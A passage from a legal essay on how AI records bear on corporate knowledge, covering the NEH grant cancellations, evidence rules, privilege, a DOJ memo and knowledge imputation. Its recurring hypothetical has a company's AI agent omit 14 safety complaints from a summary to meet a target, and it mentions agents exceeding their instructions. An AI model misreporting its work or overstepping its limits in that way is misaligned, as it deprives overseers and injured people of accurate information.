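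Will then asked whether the board had acted fairly. She assumed that it had seen a legitimate threat, but still found it excessive to exclude every ATG candidate when the directors could have put their concerns to the shareholders. She mentioned the AI transcript only in a footnote at this stage, and the result would almost certainly have been the same without it.

ATG won even though an AI record also counted against Gliksberg. On January 18, three days after first speaking to Brown, he asked ChatGPT for a "full timeline" of the tasks in an activist campaign against Empery. Will included the query in her account of that week and found it more likely than not that the two men's conversations focused on their plans for the company. The query is evidence of Gliksberg's intentions, whatever ChatGPT replied, because he chose the words. He and Brown soon moved their conversations to the messaging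 app Signal and turned on automatic deletion, so the court could not read what he wrote to Brown there.

### ChatGPT and the cancelled grants

In April 2025 more than 1,400 recipients of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency, learned that their funding had ended. The Miami Herald puts the cuts at roughly $100 million. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh had chosen most of the grants to cancel. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump had created that year.

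The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) described how National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants were chosen for cancellation. The president had ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), so NEH staff had rated their grants by how closely they related to DEI and similar subjects. Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked "N/A". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin its answer with yes or no and stay within 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it.

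Some of ChatGPT's answers were absurd. It classified as DEI a history of the plastics industry's influence on city building codes and a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs. The words "at all" in the question probably explain part of this, since even a faint connection would justify a yes. Judge Colleen McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had also inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants. She proposed no test of this, but rerunning the descriptions with a stricter question might provide one.

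Fox copied the answers into the final lists as "DEI rationales", and the lists went to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman. Nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the rationales. McDonald objected by email that some projects had no DEI component, but conceded to Fox that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. DOGE staff then wrote the termination letters and typed McDonald's name at the bottom, with his permission. McMahon concluded that McDonald's name was "a fig leaf" and that DOGE had made the decision.

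At first, the court saw none of the ChatGPT material. The government produced 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, and they did not show how anyone had selected the grants. After McMahon ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more. The additional documents mattered because the official letters explained so little. One version cited the president's agenda and the government's fiscal priorities but did not mention DEI.

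The government argued that ChatGPT had only helped with the work. According to the passage reproduced by SDNY Blog, its lawyers wrote that Fox had used it to bring out context in the grant descriptions and to "inform DEI rationale". McMahon treated this as an attempt to blame the software. She compared it to the catchphrase of a character played by comedian Flip Wilson, "The devil made me do it", and wrote: "There is no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT."

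The judge reasoned that ChatGPT had been "the Government's chosen instrument" for the project, so using it did not excuse unconstitutional conduct. The law firm Feldesman, which quotes her in *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*, considers this an important precedent.

These facts make the conclusion hard to dispute. Fox decided which grants to test, wrote the question and used the answers. He had also revealed his attitude before using ChatGPT, by searching the descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality" and sorting grants under headings that included "Craziest Grants". He admitted that these labels were subjective.

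The spreadsheet shows that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted grounds for cancelling grants and were willing to accept very poor ones. ChatGPT's answers are much weaker evidence of what any official thought about a particular project, because neither Fox nor Cavanaugh had read the applications, and quite possibly nobody at DOGE ever considered whether a history of plastics had anything to do with diversity.

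That purpose mattered to the constitutional claims because the grant holders argued that the government had singled out projects for the views they expressed and had discriminated by race and sex. McMahon found violations of both free speech and equal protection. She also ruled that DOGE had no legal power to cancel the grants, whatever its motives. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, she permanently blocked the cancellations, and the agency has begun restoring the grants.

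### Adopting an AI system's words

An AI system's words can be evidence of a person's intent if the person adopts them, for example by passing them on with approval or acting on them. Kim did both with ChatGPT's strategy. Fox adopted hundreds of short answers at once by using them as the stated reasons for cancelling grants. The words in Lane's transcript were his own, so he did not need to adopt them.

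A signature is normally good evidence that the signer accepted a document's contents, but McDonald shows that a name on a document is not always enough. McMahon looked at who had written the letters and whether McDonald could have stopped them. The executive who signed the pump company's statement would have a weaker excuse, assuming the decision was still the executive's to make. Even so, the signature would not prove that the executive knew about the 14 valve complaints.

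In Case C of the pump company example, an executive told the agent to leave out unconfirmed complaints. This is fairly similar to the grants case. The executive worded the instruction, as Fox worded the question to ChatGPT, and a court could compare it with what the executive knew and did afterwards.

Cases A and D are harder. Someone set the agent to work, but nobody requested the omission, spoke in favour of it or approved it. A claimant could quote McMahon's phrase "chosen instrument" and argue that the omission was still the company's own act. That might well persuade a court, but it would leave the company's motive unsettled. McMahon did not need to treat ChatGPT's reasons as the officials' own, because their aims were clear from what they had said and done. If the agent in case D logged that it had left out the complaints to meet its target, a court could not determine from any of the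 three rulings whether that was also the company's reason.

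## Keeping AI records and getting them admitted as evidence

An AI-written record can help prove what a company knew only if a copy survives and a judge admits it. The ChatGPT logs that Krafton's Changhan Kim deleted did not meet the first condition. In an American federal court, the pump company's weekly summary, which included the line "no new trend", would have to meet both conditions under rules that mostly assume a human author.

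### When the duty to preserve begins

Outside regulated industries, American companies may delete most of their records when they like. In *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court accepted that companies adopt retention policies partly to keep information from others, including the government. It saw nothing wrong with managers telling staff to follow such a policy in ordinary circumstances.

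That freedom ends once a company is in a lawsuit or should reasonably expect one. For the pump company, that might happen when an injured patient's lawyer writes to threaten a claim. The test is what the company should have expected, so it probably would not be excused because an AI agent had filed the letter without passing it to anyone.

From then on the company must keep relevant material that it has or controls. The federal rules define electronically stored information broadly enough to include prompts, drafts, activity logs and reasoning traces. Courts weigh the value of the material against the burden of keeping it, so a company doesn't have to save every draft of every email.

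Reasoning traces are the hardest records to preserve because some developers show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning and keep the full text, if they keep it at all, on their own servers. A court would then have to decide whether the deployer controls that text. Some courts ask whether the deployer has a legal right to obtain the text, while others ask only whether the deployer could get it in practice.

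A system may also discard the trace immediately. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), film studios sued TorrentSpy, a website that helped people find pirated files, and wanted data on users' requests, which passed through the server's memory but which the site did not log. The court ruled that even data held this briefly was electronically stored information. It ordered the site to start keeping the data but did not punish it for what was already lost. A similar order against the pump company would preserve future traces but would not recover those from the quarter in which the 14 valve complaints disappeared.

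### Penalties for lost records

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic information that a party should have preserved for a lawsuit.

| What the court finds | What it may do |
|---|---|
| The party took reasonable steps, or other evidence can replace what it lost | Nothing under this rule |
| The party did not take reasonable steps, and the loss harms its opponent | Order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm |
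| The party intended to deprive its opponent of the information | Presume that the information was unfavorable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, dismiss the case or enter judgment against the party |

The harshest penalties therefore require proof of intent, which is difficult if an AI agent deleted the records. In Rivasseau's experiment, a chief executive asked for the messages to disappear, so a court could find intent in that request. Suppose instead that, after the lawyer's letter arrived, the pump company's agent deleted old complaints to free storage space. The company may well have failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, since it could have withdrawn the agent's power to delete. But nobody meant to deprive the patient of evidence, and carelessness is not enough for the harshest penalties. The patient would probably get only a milder remedy, such as permission to tell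 the jury about the deletion.

A company can't use automatic deletion to excuse missing records if it could have switched the deletion off. In the Google Play antitrust litigation, Google had let employees decide whether to save internal chats, which were otherwise deleted after 24 hours. Judge James Donato found in 2023 that Google had intended to keep the chats out of the case, and he later told the jury it could assume the chats would have been unfavorable to Google. A claimant could make the same argument against a company that set an AI tool to erase prompts after every session.

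Federal criminal law also punishes anyone who destroys a record to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not yet begun, with up to 20 years in prison. That offence again requires intent, but a company may be held in contempt of court even if it meant well. Morrison Foerster's *Partial Compliance Is Not Compliance* describes a case in which the Justice Department asked for a company to be held in contempt because its response to a search warrant was incomplete, even though it had repeatedly tried to respond. The law firm concludes that good faith won't be enough if a company lacks data it should have retained.

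### Whether machine output is hearsay

A preserved record may still be excluded under the rule against hearsay. That rule generally prevents a party from using a statement made outside court to prove that what it asserts is true. The Federal Rules of Evidence define a statement as a person's assertion, and several appeals courts have concluded that a machine's own output is not hearsay.

In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man said border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. Prosecutors used a Google Earth image with a marker at the coordinates the agents had recorded. The court held that the marker would be hearsay if a person had placed and labeled it by hand, but not if the program had placed it automatically.

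A language model's summary is probably not hearsay either, because no person made the assertion. Unlike a map marker, though, the summary repeats or condenses what customers wrote. Anyone who uses it to prove that valves failed therefore also relies on the customers' statements, which are inadmissible hearsay unless an exception applies.

In a case about what a company knew, a party often needs to prove only that the company received complaints, not that they were true. The party's purpose in offering a record therefore matters more than who or what wrote it.

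| Who offers what, and why | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| The patient offers the 14 complaints to show that the company had received warnings | Little, since it does not matter here whether the complaints were true |
| The patient offers the same complaints to show that valves failed | Hearsay, because customers wrote them |
| The patient offers the summary to show what the executive had read | Proving that this was the version the executive saw |
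| The company offers the summary to show that there was no trend | Proving that the agent's conclusion was reliable |

The last row shows a weakness in the hearsay rule. If an employee had written "no new trend", the company would normally need a hearsay exception to use the sentence as proof that there was no new trend. If an AI agent wrote it, the hearsay objection probably fails, even though nobody can cross-examine the agent.

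### When the agent's words count against the company

Under Evidence Rule 801(d)(2)(D), a party can use a statement by its opponent's "agent or employee" if that person made it about their work and while employed. An AI agent almost certainly does not qualify. In its 2006 restatement of agency law, the American Law Institute treated computer programs as instruments of the people who use them and concluded that they cannot be agents.

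If an AI agent's output is not hearsay, a claimant doesn't need a hearsay exception to have it admitted. But to use a sentence in the agent's log to prove what the organization knew or intended, the claimant must still connect that sentence to a person.

A party can also adopt someone else's words under Rule 801(d)(2)(B) by showing that it accepts them as true, most clearly by signing the statement. Merely receiving a document is usually not enough, though in *United States v. Paulino* (1994) a federal appeals court held that possession could amount to adoption if the circumstances meaningfully tied the holder to the document. An executive who opened the safety summary every Monday and planned production around it might meet that test, but an executive whose assistant archived it unread should not.

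A related amendment to the federal rules of evidence would make any testifying witness's earlier inconsistent statement admissible despite a hearsay objection. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), which drafts changes to those rules, supported the amendment, and it was due to take effect on December 1, 2026, subject to final approval. Suppose an engineer at the company's valve supplier denies at trial having known of any fault, but had once asked a chatbot how to fix it. Under the amendment, the jury could treat that prompt as proof of the fault as well as a reason to doubt the witness.

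### Business records and authentication

The business-records exception lets courts admit routine records that would otherwise be excluded as hearsay. Someone with knowledge must have supplied the information at about the time of the events, and the business must have made such records regularly. The judge can still exclude a record if the opponent shows that its source or the way it was made is untrustworthy.

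The business-records exception to the hearsay rule works better for the material an AI agent summarizes, such as an engineer's test results, than for the agent's weekly summary. The summary is regular and prompt, but the customers who know about the faults have no business duty to report them accurately, and the agent has no first-hand knowledge of them.

Rule 803(7), another exception, could cause more trouble. It allows a party to use the absence of an entry in a regularly kept record as evidence that something did not happen. The pump company might point to a year of summaries that mention no valve faults. The patient could reply that Lin and colleagues found omission to be the most common failure in AI summaries of patient records, and that this agent had demonstrably left out 14 complaints.

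Authentication is usually easier. The party offering a record needs enough evidence for a jury to find that the record is what the party claims. Since 2017, a qualified person has been able to certify an electronic system's output in writing instead of testifying. Such a certificate can establish that the agent produced a file on a particular date. To rely on the file's conclusion, the company would also have to show that the agent produces accurate results, which is much harder if the company has since changed the model or the prompt.

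The original complaints still matter because a party who wants to prove what a document said must normally produce the document itself. A summary can take its place only if the originals are unavailable for a good reason or, under a separate rule, are too numerous to examine conveniently in court.

### Proposed Rule 707

Under Evidence Rule 702, judges already ask whether an expert witness's opinion would help the jury, rests on enough facts, and comes from reliable methods applied reliably. But a party may offer a machine's conclusion without calling an expert, and Rule 702 does not clearly apply then, according to an objection presented to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025). In May 2025, the committee recommended publishing for comment a new Rule 707 that would have applied the same tests to the machine's output (*Report to the Standing Committee*, 2025).

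Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) stresses that the proposal was narrow and covered only AI output equivalent to an expert opinion. If the company offered the words "no new trend" to prove that no trend existed, the rule would arguably apply, because a human statistician who reached that conclusion would have to defend it as an expert. The rule would not apply if the patient offered the same words to show what an executive had read.

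The public response was mostly discouraging. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed speculative future needs, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The Washington Legal Foundation supported the aim but warned that the text would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence (*WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI*, 2026).

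Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered the related fear that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. "On the contrary," she wrote, "the status quo already allows this." Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes her and reports that she preferred the term "computer-generated conclusions" to "machine-generated evidence". Roth's argument is the stronger one, because parties can already offer this evidence without a reliability test. Adding a test can hardly make the evidence easier to use, unless judges read the rule as an endorsement.

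The committee nevertheless declined to advance the proposal on May 7, 2026. Its chairman, Judge Jesse Furman (2026), recommended no action for now and planned further study in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. In May, Bloomberg Law estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. A meeting with technical experts was planned for October 15, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

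Individual judges will have to apply the existing rules, and they might not issue general instructions of their own. The law firm Baker Botts reports that the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, plans no standing orders specific to AI.

### Privilege after Heppner

Even a relevant and reliable record can stay out of court if it is privileged. Bradley Heppner, who was facing securities fraud charges, prepared defence notes with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. In February 2026 a New York federal court did not let him withhold them from prosecutors, as Arshad (2026) recounts in *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court*.

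In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered notes Heppner had made using Claude. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice. Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner had used a consumer version whose privacy policy allowed Anthropic to disclose users' data to others, including the government. Sending the notes to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. Work-product protection covers material prepared for litigation, but Rakoff held that it did not apply because Heppner had not acted at his lawyers' direction. He left open whether the answer would differ if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude.

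A federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite result the same month in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employment case. The claimant, who had no lawyer, had used ChatGPT to prepare her case, and the employer wanted to see the material. The judge protected it as work product. He reasoned that ChatGPT was a tool, not a person, so using it did not amount to showing her work to the other side.

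The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because Warner was acting as her own lawyer, whereas Heppner had lawyers who had not asked for the notes. But the judges did disagree about whether typing into a chatbot is more like telling a stranger or writing in a notebook. The notebook comparison seems better for work-product protection, which a person normally loses only by exposing the material to an opponent. Confidentiality matters more for attorney-client privilege, so a company whose contract forbids the provider to use or disclose its data would have a stronger argument than Heppner had.

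Neither ruling would help the pump company withhold its weekly summary. The agent wrote it to help run the business, and sending a copy to the legal department would not turn it into a request for legal advice.

### The Justice Department's memorandum

Rule 37(e) does not punish a company for choosing to keep almost no records before it foresees a dispute, but federal prosecutors can now take that choice into account. On December 3, 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche sent them a nine-page memorandum on judging compliance programs at companies that develop or use AI. He calls AI "Super Intelligence" because a September 2026 presidential order directs federal agencies to use that name. The term covers ordinary business software as well as the most advanced models.

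Blanche issued the memorandum alongside a new task force that coordinates the Justice Department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). The Department of Justice (2026) described the memorandum as a way to make its assessments predictable. The memorandum supplements general guidance from the Department of Justice (2024), under which prosecutors already asked how a company adapts to emerging risks.

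*DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) gives the fullest account. The first of the DOJ memorandum's six principles is that using AI "does not change the elements of an offense". A system's unexpected behavior does not by itself make anyone guilty, and giving a task to AI does not shield the company or its staff from liability.

The second principle separates poor controls from criminal intent. Prosecutors may find that a company supervised its AI badly, but under most statutes that does not establish a mental state. Exceptions, such as the Bank Secrecy Act, appear in a footnote. Misconduct also does not prove that a compliance program was ineffective.

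Under the third principle, prosecutors ask the department's usual questions about whether a program is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. Under the fourth, which covers delegation, they look at what the company permitted the system to do, who was responsible for overseeing it, and whether the controls suited the risks. Telling an agent to "follow the law" is not enough to show that the controls worked.

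Under the fifth principle, prosecutors should ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people told the system to do, what they decided and did themselves, what warnings were raised, and what the system did. They may also ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside suppliers, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

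Blanche gives zero data retention as an example of a choice prosecutors should examine. Zero data retention means that an AI provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them, with exceptions that vary by provider. Prosecutors are to ask whether the choice was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. A company could stop its provider from storing anything and still do well under this test if it kept its own copy of what the agent received and did.

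According to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), prosecutors may also give a company credit for detecting a problem early, particularly if that allowed the company to fix the problem and report itself. They will consider how well the company's leaders appear to understand the risks. The DOJ memorandum also refers companies to the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, released in September.

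The memorandum "creates no new legal obligations" and does not prescribe any technology or method of keeping records. But companies under investigation have a strong interest in satisfying prosecutors, who decide whether to bring charges and how much leniency to offer. A general counsel would therefore be unwise to ignore the test just because it is not binding. The test has less influence on a company that doubts it will be investigated, or that expects a complete record to show a crime.

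If the pump company kept the complaints, the agent's instructions and its activity log, prosecutors could probably tell whether an executive had ordered the omission, as in case C, or the agent had made it while pursuing a target, as in case D. If the company kept only the summary, they might never find out. Under the second principle, though, they could not treat the gap in the records as proof that someone had known about the fault.

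### Firms that must keep records anyway

Some firms must keep records whether or not they expect a dispute. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires American broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or themselves, to keep copies of communications relating to their business for at least three years. The rule covers internal memoranda, so it very likely covers an AI summary circulated among staff. It is less clear whether a prompt typed into a chatbot is a "communication". Since 2023, firms have been able to meet the storage requirements with a system that can recreate the original of any record that someone alters or deletes. This is close to what Blanche wants prosecutors to look for.

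Medical device makers must keep files on reportable injuries and malfunctions for two years from the event or for the expected life of the device, whichever is longer. This rule might well cover the pump company's three complaints involving hospital stays. If so, the files would preserve the facts that the summary omitted.

The European Union's AI Act requires systems that it classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in recruitment or credit decisions, to be able to record events automatically. Deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses of this kind. A deployer sued over events in 2026 may therefore have had no duty under the Act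 to keep logs. Six months is also short, since many lawsuits begin years after the events.

American federal agencies must comply with the Federal Records Act, and *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), from the US National Archives, explains how they should decide which AI inputs, outputs and audit trails count as records. The guidance does not bind companies, but it would apply to material like the ChatGPT answers behind the cancelled humanities grants.

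### How much to keep

Keeping every record would give courts the most evidence, and storage is cheap, but review is expensive. If 500 employees each have 20 exchanges with an AI system on each of 250 working days, the company accumulates 2.5 million exchanges in a year. A lawyer reading 100 an hour would need 25,000 hours to read them all. AI could do much of the reading, but the parties would then be relying on another summarizer that might leave something out.

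Privacy is a stronger objection. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because the *New York Times* and other publishers wanted evidence for their copyright claims. The order covered conversations that users with no part in the dispute had chosen to delete. OpenAI's general duty to keep new conversations ended that September. A company that keeps every prompt also keeps its customers' medical details and its employees' personal questions. Hackers may steal this information, and European law forbids the company to hold it for longer than necessary.

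Keeping AI records may also discourage candor. An engineer who expects a lawyer to read every prompt may not ask an AI system whether a valve is dangerous, and the company may then be slower to find the fault. This risk is real but easy to exaggerate, since people still write revealing emails even though courts have long read them. Kim typed his questions to ChatGPT even after a colleague had warned him that his plan could lead to a lawsuit.

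The best compromise is probably to keep some records longer than others. The original complaints and the agent's instructions, model version, settings, actions and final summary take up little space, and they would let an expert rerun the agent to find out why the complaints disappeared. A record of who opened the summary would help show what people knew. Reasoning traces are bulkier and more likely to repeat private information, so a company could reasonably delete them after a few months unless something goes wrong. But if it keeps neither the traces nor the inputs, a court may not even be able to establish what information reached the agent.

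## When a fact was held only by the software

Suppose the pump company kept every record, and its logs prove that all 14 valve complaints reached the AI agent but that no employee opened one. Whether the company counts as having known about the fault depends on the legal rule. Some rules require that a person knew, while others require only that a message arrived or that a careful company would have noticed the problem.

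### Why imputation needs a person

American courts usually attribute knowledge to a company by imputation, which means they treat what an employee or other legal agent knows as known by the company. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the rules, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. Under section 5.03, the company has notice of a fact that its agent "knows or has reason to know" if the fact is material to the agent's duties.

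In *Dye v. Tamko*, a 2018 appeals case, the court held homeowners to contract terms printed on the outside of shingle packages, even though the homeowners had never seen them. The roofers they hired had ordered and opened the packages, and so had notice of the terms while acting for the homeowners (American Law Institute, 2018). If a machine had opened the packages, there would have been no roofer's knowledge to attribute to the homeowners.

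A computer program cannot be a legal agent, so section 5.03 does not reach what only a program processed. Even if a program could be an agent, "reason to know" would be hard to apply to it. The phrase covers what an ordinary person would infer from known facts, and it is unclear what a summarizer had reason to infer when it processed 14 similar complaints and wrote "no new trend".

The main exception to imputation also assumes that the agent has a mind. According to *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement* (Loewenstein, 2013), courts do not impute to a principal what an agent learned while acting entirely against the principal's interests, as an embezzling bookkeeper does. An AI agent that hides complaints to meet a target is not enriching itself, and the company chose the target.

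If a clerk had read the complaints, the company would very probably have had notice of the valve fault. When the company replaces the clerk with software, it loses the clerk's knowledge, which may leave it better off in court. Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that agency law stops people who act through agents from escaping the consequences of that choice. The same reasoning seems to apply to people who act through software.

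An article in Communications of the ACM proposes closing the gap by treating sophisticated programs as legal agents. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, oppose applying agency law directly to programs. They consider AI agents "fundamentally software" and would instead use agency law to identify problems for engineers to solve, partly by restricting what an agent can do through its connections to other systems.

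Even if the law treated software as an agent, the question of what it knows would remain. *Attribution of Knowledge to Artificial Agents and Their Principals* (Chopra and White, 2005) tries to answer it on pragmatic grounds. Their later paper, *Privacy and Artificial Agents, or, Is Google Reading My Email?*, argues that software can violate someone's privacy even if no person reads the data, and that what matters is what the software is able and empowered to do with it. By that standard, the pump company's agent knew of the complaints, since its job was to act on them. But a court may not need to decide what the software knew, because several older rules don't require awareness.

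### Messages nobody read

The clearest of these rules is in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every American state except New York has adopted. A message counts as received once it enters a system that the recipient uses for such messages, if the system can process it and the recipient can retrieve it. It counts "even if no individual is aware of its receipt". The Act also allows two programs to form a contract without anyone reviewing the terms.

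The Act covers only parties who have agreed to deal electronically. A hospital that emails a complaint to the address the company gave it is more likely to meet that condition than a patient who has never dealt with the company. The Act also determines only when a message arrived, and other law governs the consequences.

Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in almost every state, an organization has notice of a fact once the fact reaches the individual handling the transaction, or once it would have reached that individual if the organization had exercised due diligence. Due diligence means keeping reasonable routines for passing on significant information, and reasonably following them. So a company can have notice of a complaint that its software filtered out, if a reasonable routine would have passed it on to the person handling the transaction.

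Under the doctrine of constructive knowledge, a court treats someone as knowing what a reasonable person in their position would have known. AI may well expand what that covers. Perrier (2025) argues in *Operationalising Extended Cognition* that a board that missed a fact it could have found in milliseconds has a much weaker excuse than one that would have needed archivists to search for months. This is persuasive if something should have prompted the board to search, though the search might still have missed the fact.

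Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that a deployer ought to know an AI agent could cause harm by exceeding its instructions, because published incidents have already shown agents exceeding theirs. They would hold directors to the same standard for agents that staff use without permission.

### The German duty to organize knowledge

The German Civil Code attributes a representative's knowledge to the person represented. In a 1996 case about a sale of contaminated land, the Federal Court of Justice extended this beyond what any representative remembered. It held that an organization must arrange for important information to be recorded, kept for a suitable time and consulted when needed. If it does not, a court can treat it as knowing what it would have found in proper files.

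The court reasoned that it would be unfair for someone who buys from a company to be worse off than someone who buys from an individual, who would remember the contamination. The company should have recorded a fact if it seemed likely enough at the time that the fact would matter later, and should have looked the fact up if it had a particular reason to.

A company should plainly keep complaints about its medical devices on file, and it has a very good reason to consult them if it plans to publish a statement about faults. It would hardly matter that only software had processed the complaints, since the duty concerns the company's routines. In a contract dispute, a German court might therefore treat the pump company as knowing about the complaints.

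The 1996 decision also warned against turning attributed knowledge into a fiction that demands far more of an organization than any human could manage. A company may find it harder to rely on that limit if its AI system can search every document in seconds. In 2016 the same court refused to find an intentional wrong by combining what several people separately knew, and required one of the company's senior representatives to have had the guilty state of mind.

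### Quoine v B2C2

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned contracts that computer programs had made while nobody was watching. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and supplied most of the standing offers to buy and sell that kept trading going. On April 13, 2017, it changed some passwords but forgot to update them in the program that placed those offers, so the program stopped placing new ones.

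By April 19 few offers were left. The exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed the currency Ethereum might be unable to repay, and automatically bought Ethereum for them at the best available price. The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose software offered Ethereum at 10 Bitcoin each whenever it had too little market data. The going rate was about 0.04 Bitcoin. In 13 trades B2C2 received about 3,092 Bitcoin for 309 Ethereum, which would normally have sold for about 12 Bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

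Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake. In Singapore a contract is void if one side actually knew that the other was mistaken about a fundamental term. A court can also set a contract aside if that side should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew of the trades when they happened.

That did not stop the contracts from forming. The majority cited a 2007 English case that held insurers to policies software had issued automatically, before the insurers knew about them. But the defence of mistake depended on knowledge, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge to examine.

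The majority looked to the programmer's knowledge. Maxime Boonen, a B2C2 director, had written almost all of its trading software, which was deterministic, so it always produced the same output from the same input. The majority asked whether he had known, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept his price of 10 Bitcoin, and whether he had set out to exploit this. They concluded that he had not. He had added the price largely so that the software could keep running without market data, and thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at it. The majority also doubted that the buyers had been mistaken about a term of the contract, since their error was to assume that the exchange would work properly.

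The majority took into account anything the programmer, or whoever was running the software, learned up to the time the contract was made. If Boonen had discovered Quoine's fault on April 18 and left his software running to profit from it, B2C2 might well have lost. This rule is probably the most useful part of the judgment for companies that use AI. A company that learns in March that its summarizer drops complaints could not easily rely in June on what it believed when it installed the system.

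Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He thought it artificial to test the contracts by what Boonen had foreseen long before the trades, and would have asked what any reasonable trader would think on learning of them. Boonen's own reaction, in an email to Quoine at 6:15 the next morning, was that there had been a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have let Quoine reverse the trades because it could do so without harming anyone who had relied on them.

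The majority found this kind of hypothetical artificial too, because the traders had agreed to let their programs make contracts without a final human check. Mance has the better argument on the facts, given how quickly Boonen recognized the error. But the majority's rule gives traders more certainty, which matters when a program may resell a purchase within seconds.

### When no programmer foresaw the output

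The majority limited its approach to deterministic programs like Boonen's. The trial judge had expected the law to develop for AI that might have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses systems whose output can vary and that run without human involvement.

The main difficulty, more than randomness, is that nobody can predict a language model's answer by inspecting the model. This is true even when a company sets the model to give nearly the same answer every time, as it often can. Boonen chose the number 10, but nobody at the pump company or the model's developer chose the words "no new trend".

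It is also unclear who would count as the programmer. The developer trained the model, another firm may have built the agent, and someone at the pump company wrote its instructions. None of them had seen the complaints, so a court that considered only what they knew would find no knowledge of the valve fault. The majority's approach would work better if one of them had foreseen the type of error, because it did not require a programmer to foresee every detail of a mistake. An employee who had noticed that the agent tended to drop unconfirmed complaints, and was happy to let it continue, would find it hard to deny knowing about the problem.

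Mance's test works better for AI because it requires no prediction. A court would ask what a competent safety manager would have concluded from the 14 complaints. But Mance proposed it for undoing a contract, where the losing side only gives back a windfall. Using it to punish a company would mean treating what someone would have known as actual knowledge.

### Deadlines that start with awareness

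The same problem arises when a company must report an incident within a fixed time of learning about it.

| Law | Usual deadline | What starts it |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | Discovering a critical safety incident |
| EU data-protection law | 72 hours | Becoming aware of a breach of personal data |
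| US medical device rules | 30 days | An employee becoming aware of a reportable event |

The New York and California laws apply to developers of the most advanced AI models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced a 2025 version. According to Davis Polk (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

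A memo from Hochul, which appears in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), mentioned only a "determination" that an incident had occurred as the trigger for the reporting deadline. A developer could have postponed that deadline by postponing its decision. Under the final text, quoted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the deadline also runs from when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) treats this standard and the shorter deadline as differences from California's law.

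Suppose an AI monitor flags an incident at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody reads the alert until 9 a.m. on Monday. The developer's deadline is 6 p.m. on Monday if the clock started with the alert, or 9 a.m. on Thursday if it started when someone read it. The quoted wording refers to the developer, not its employees, so a regulator could argue that the developer learned of the incident when its monitor detected it.

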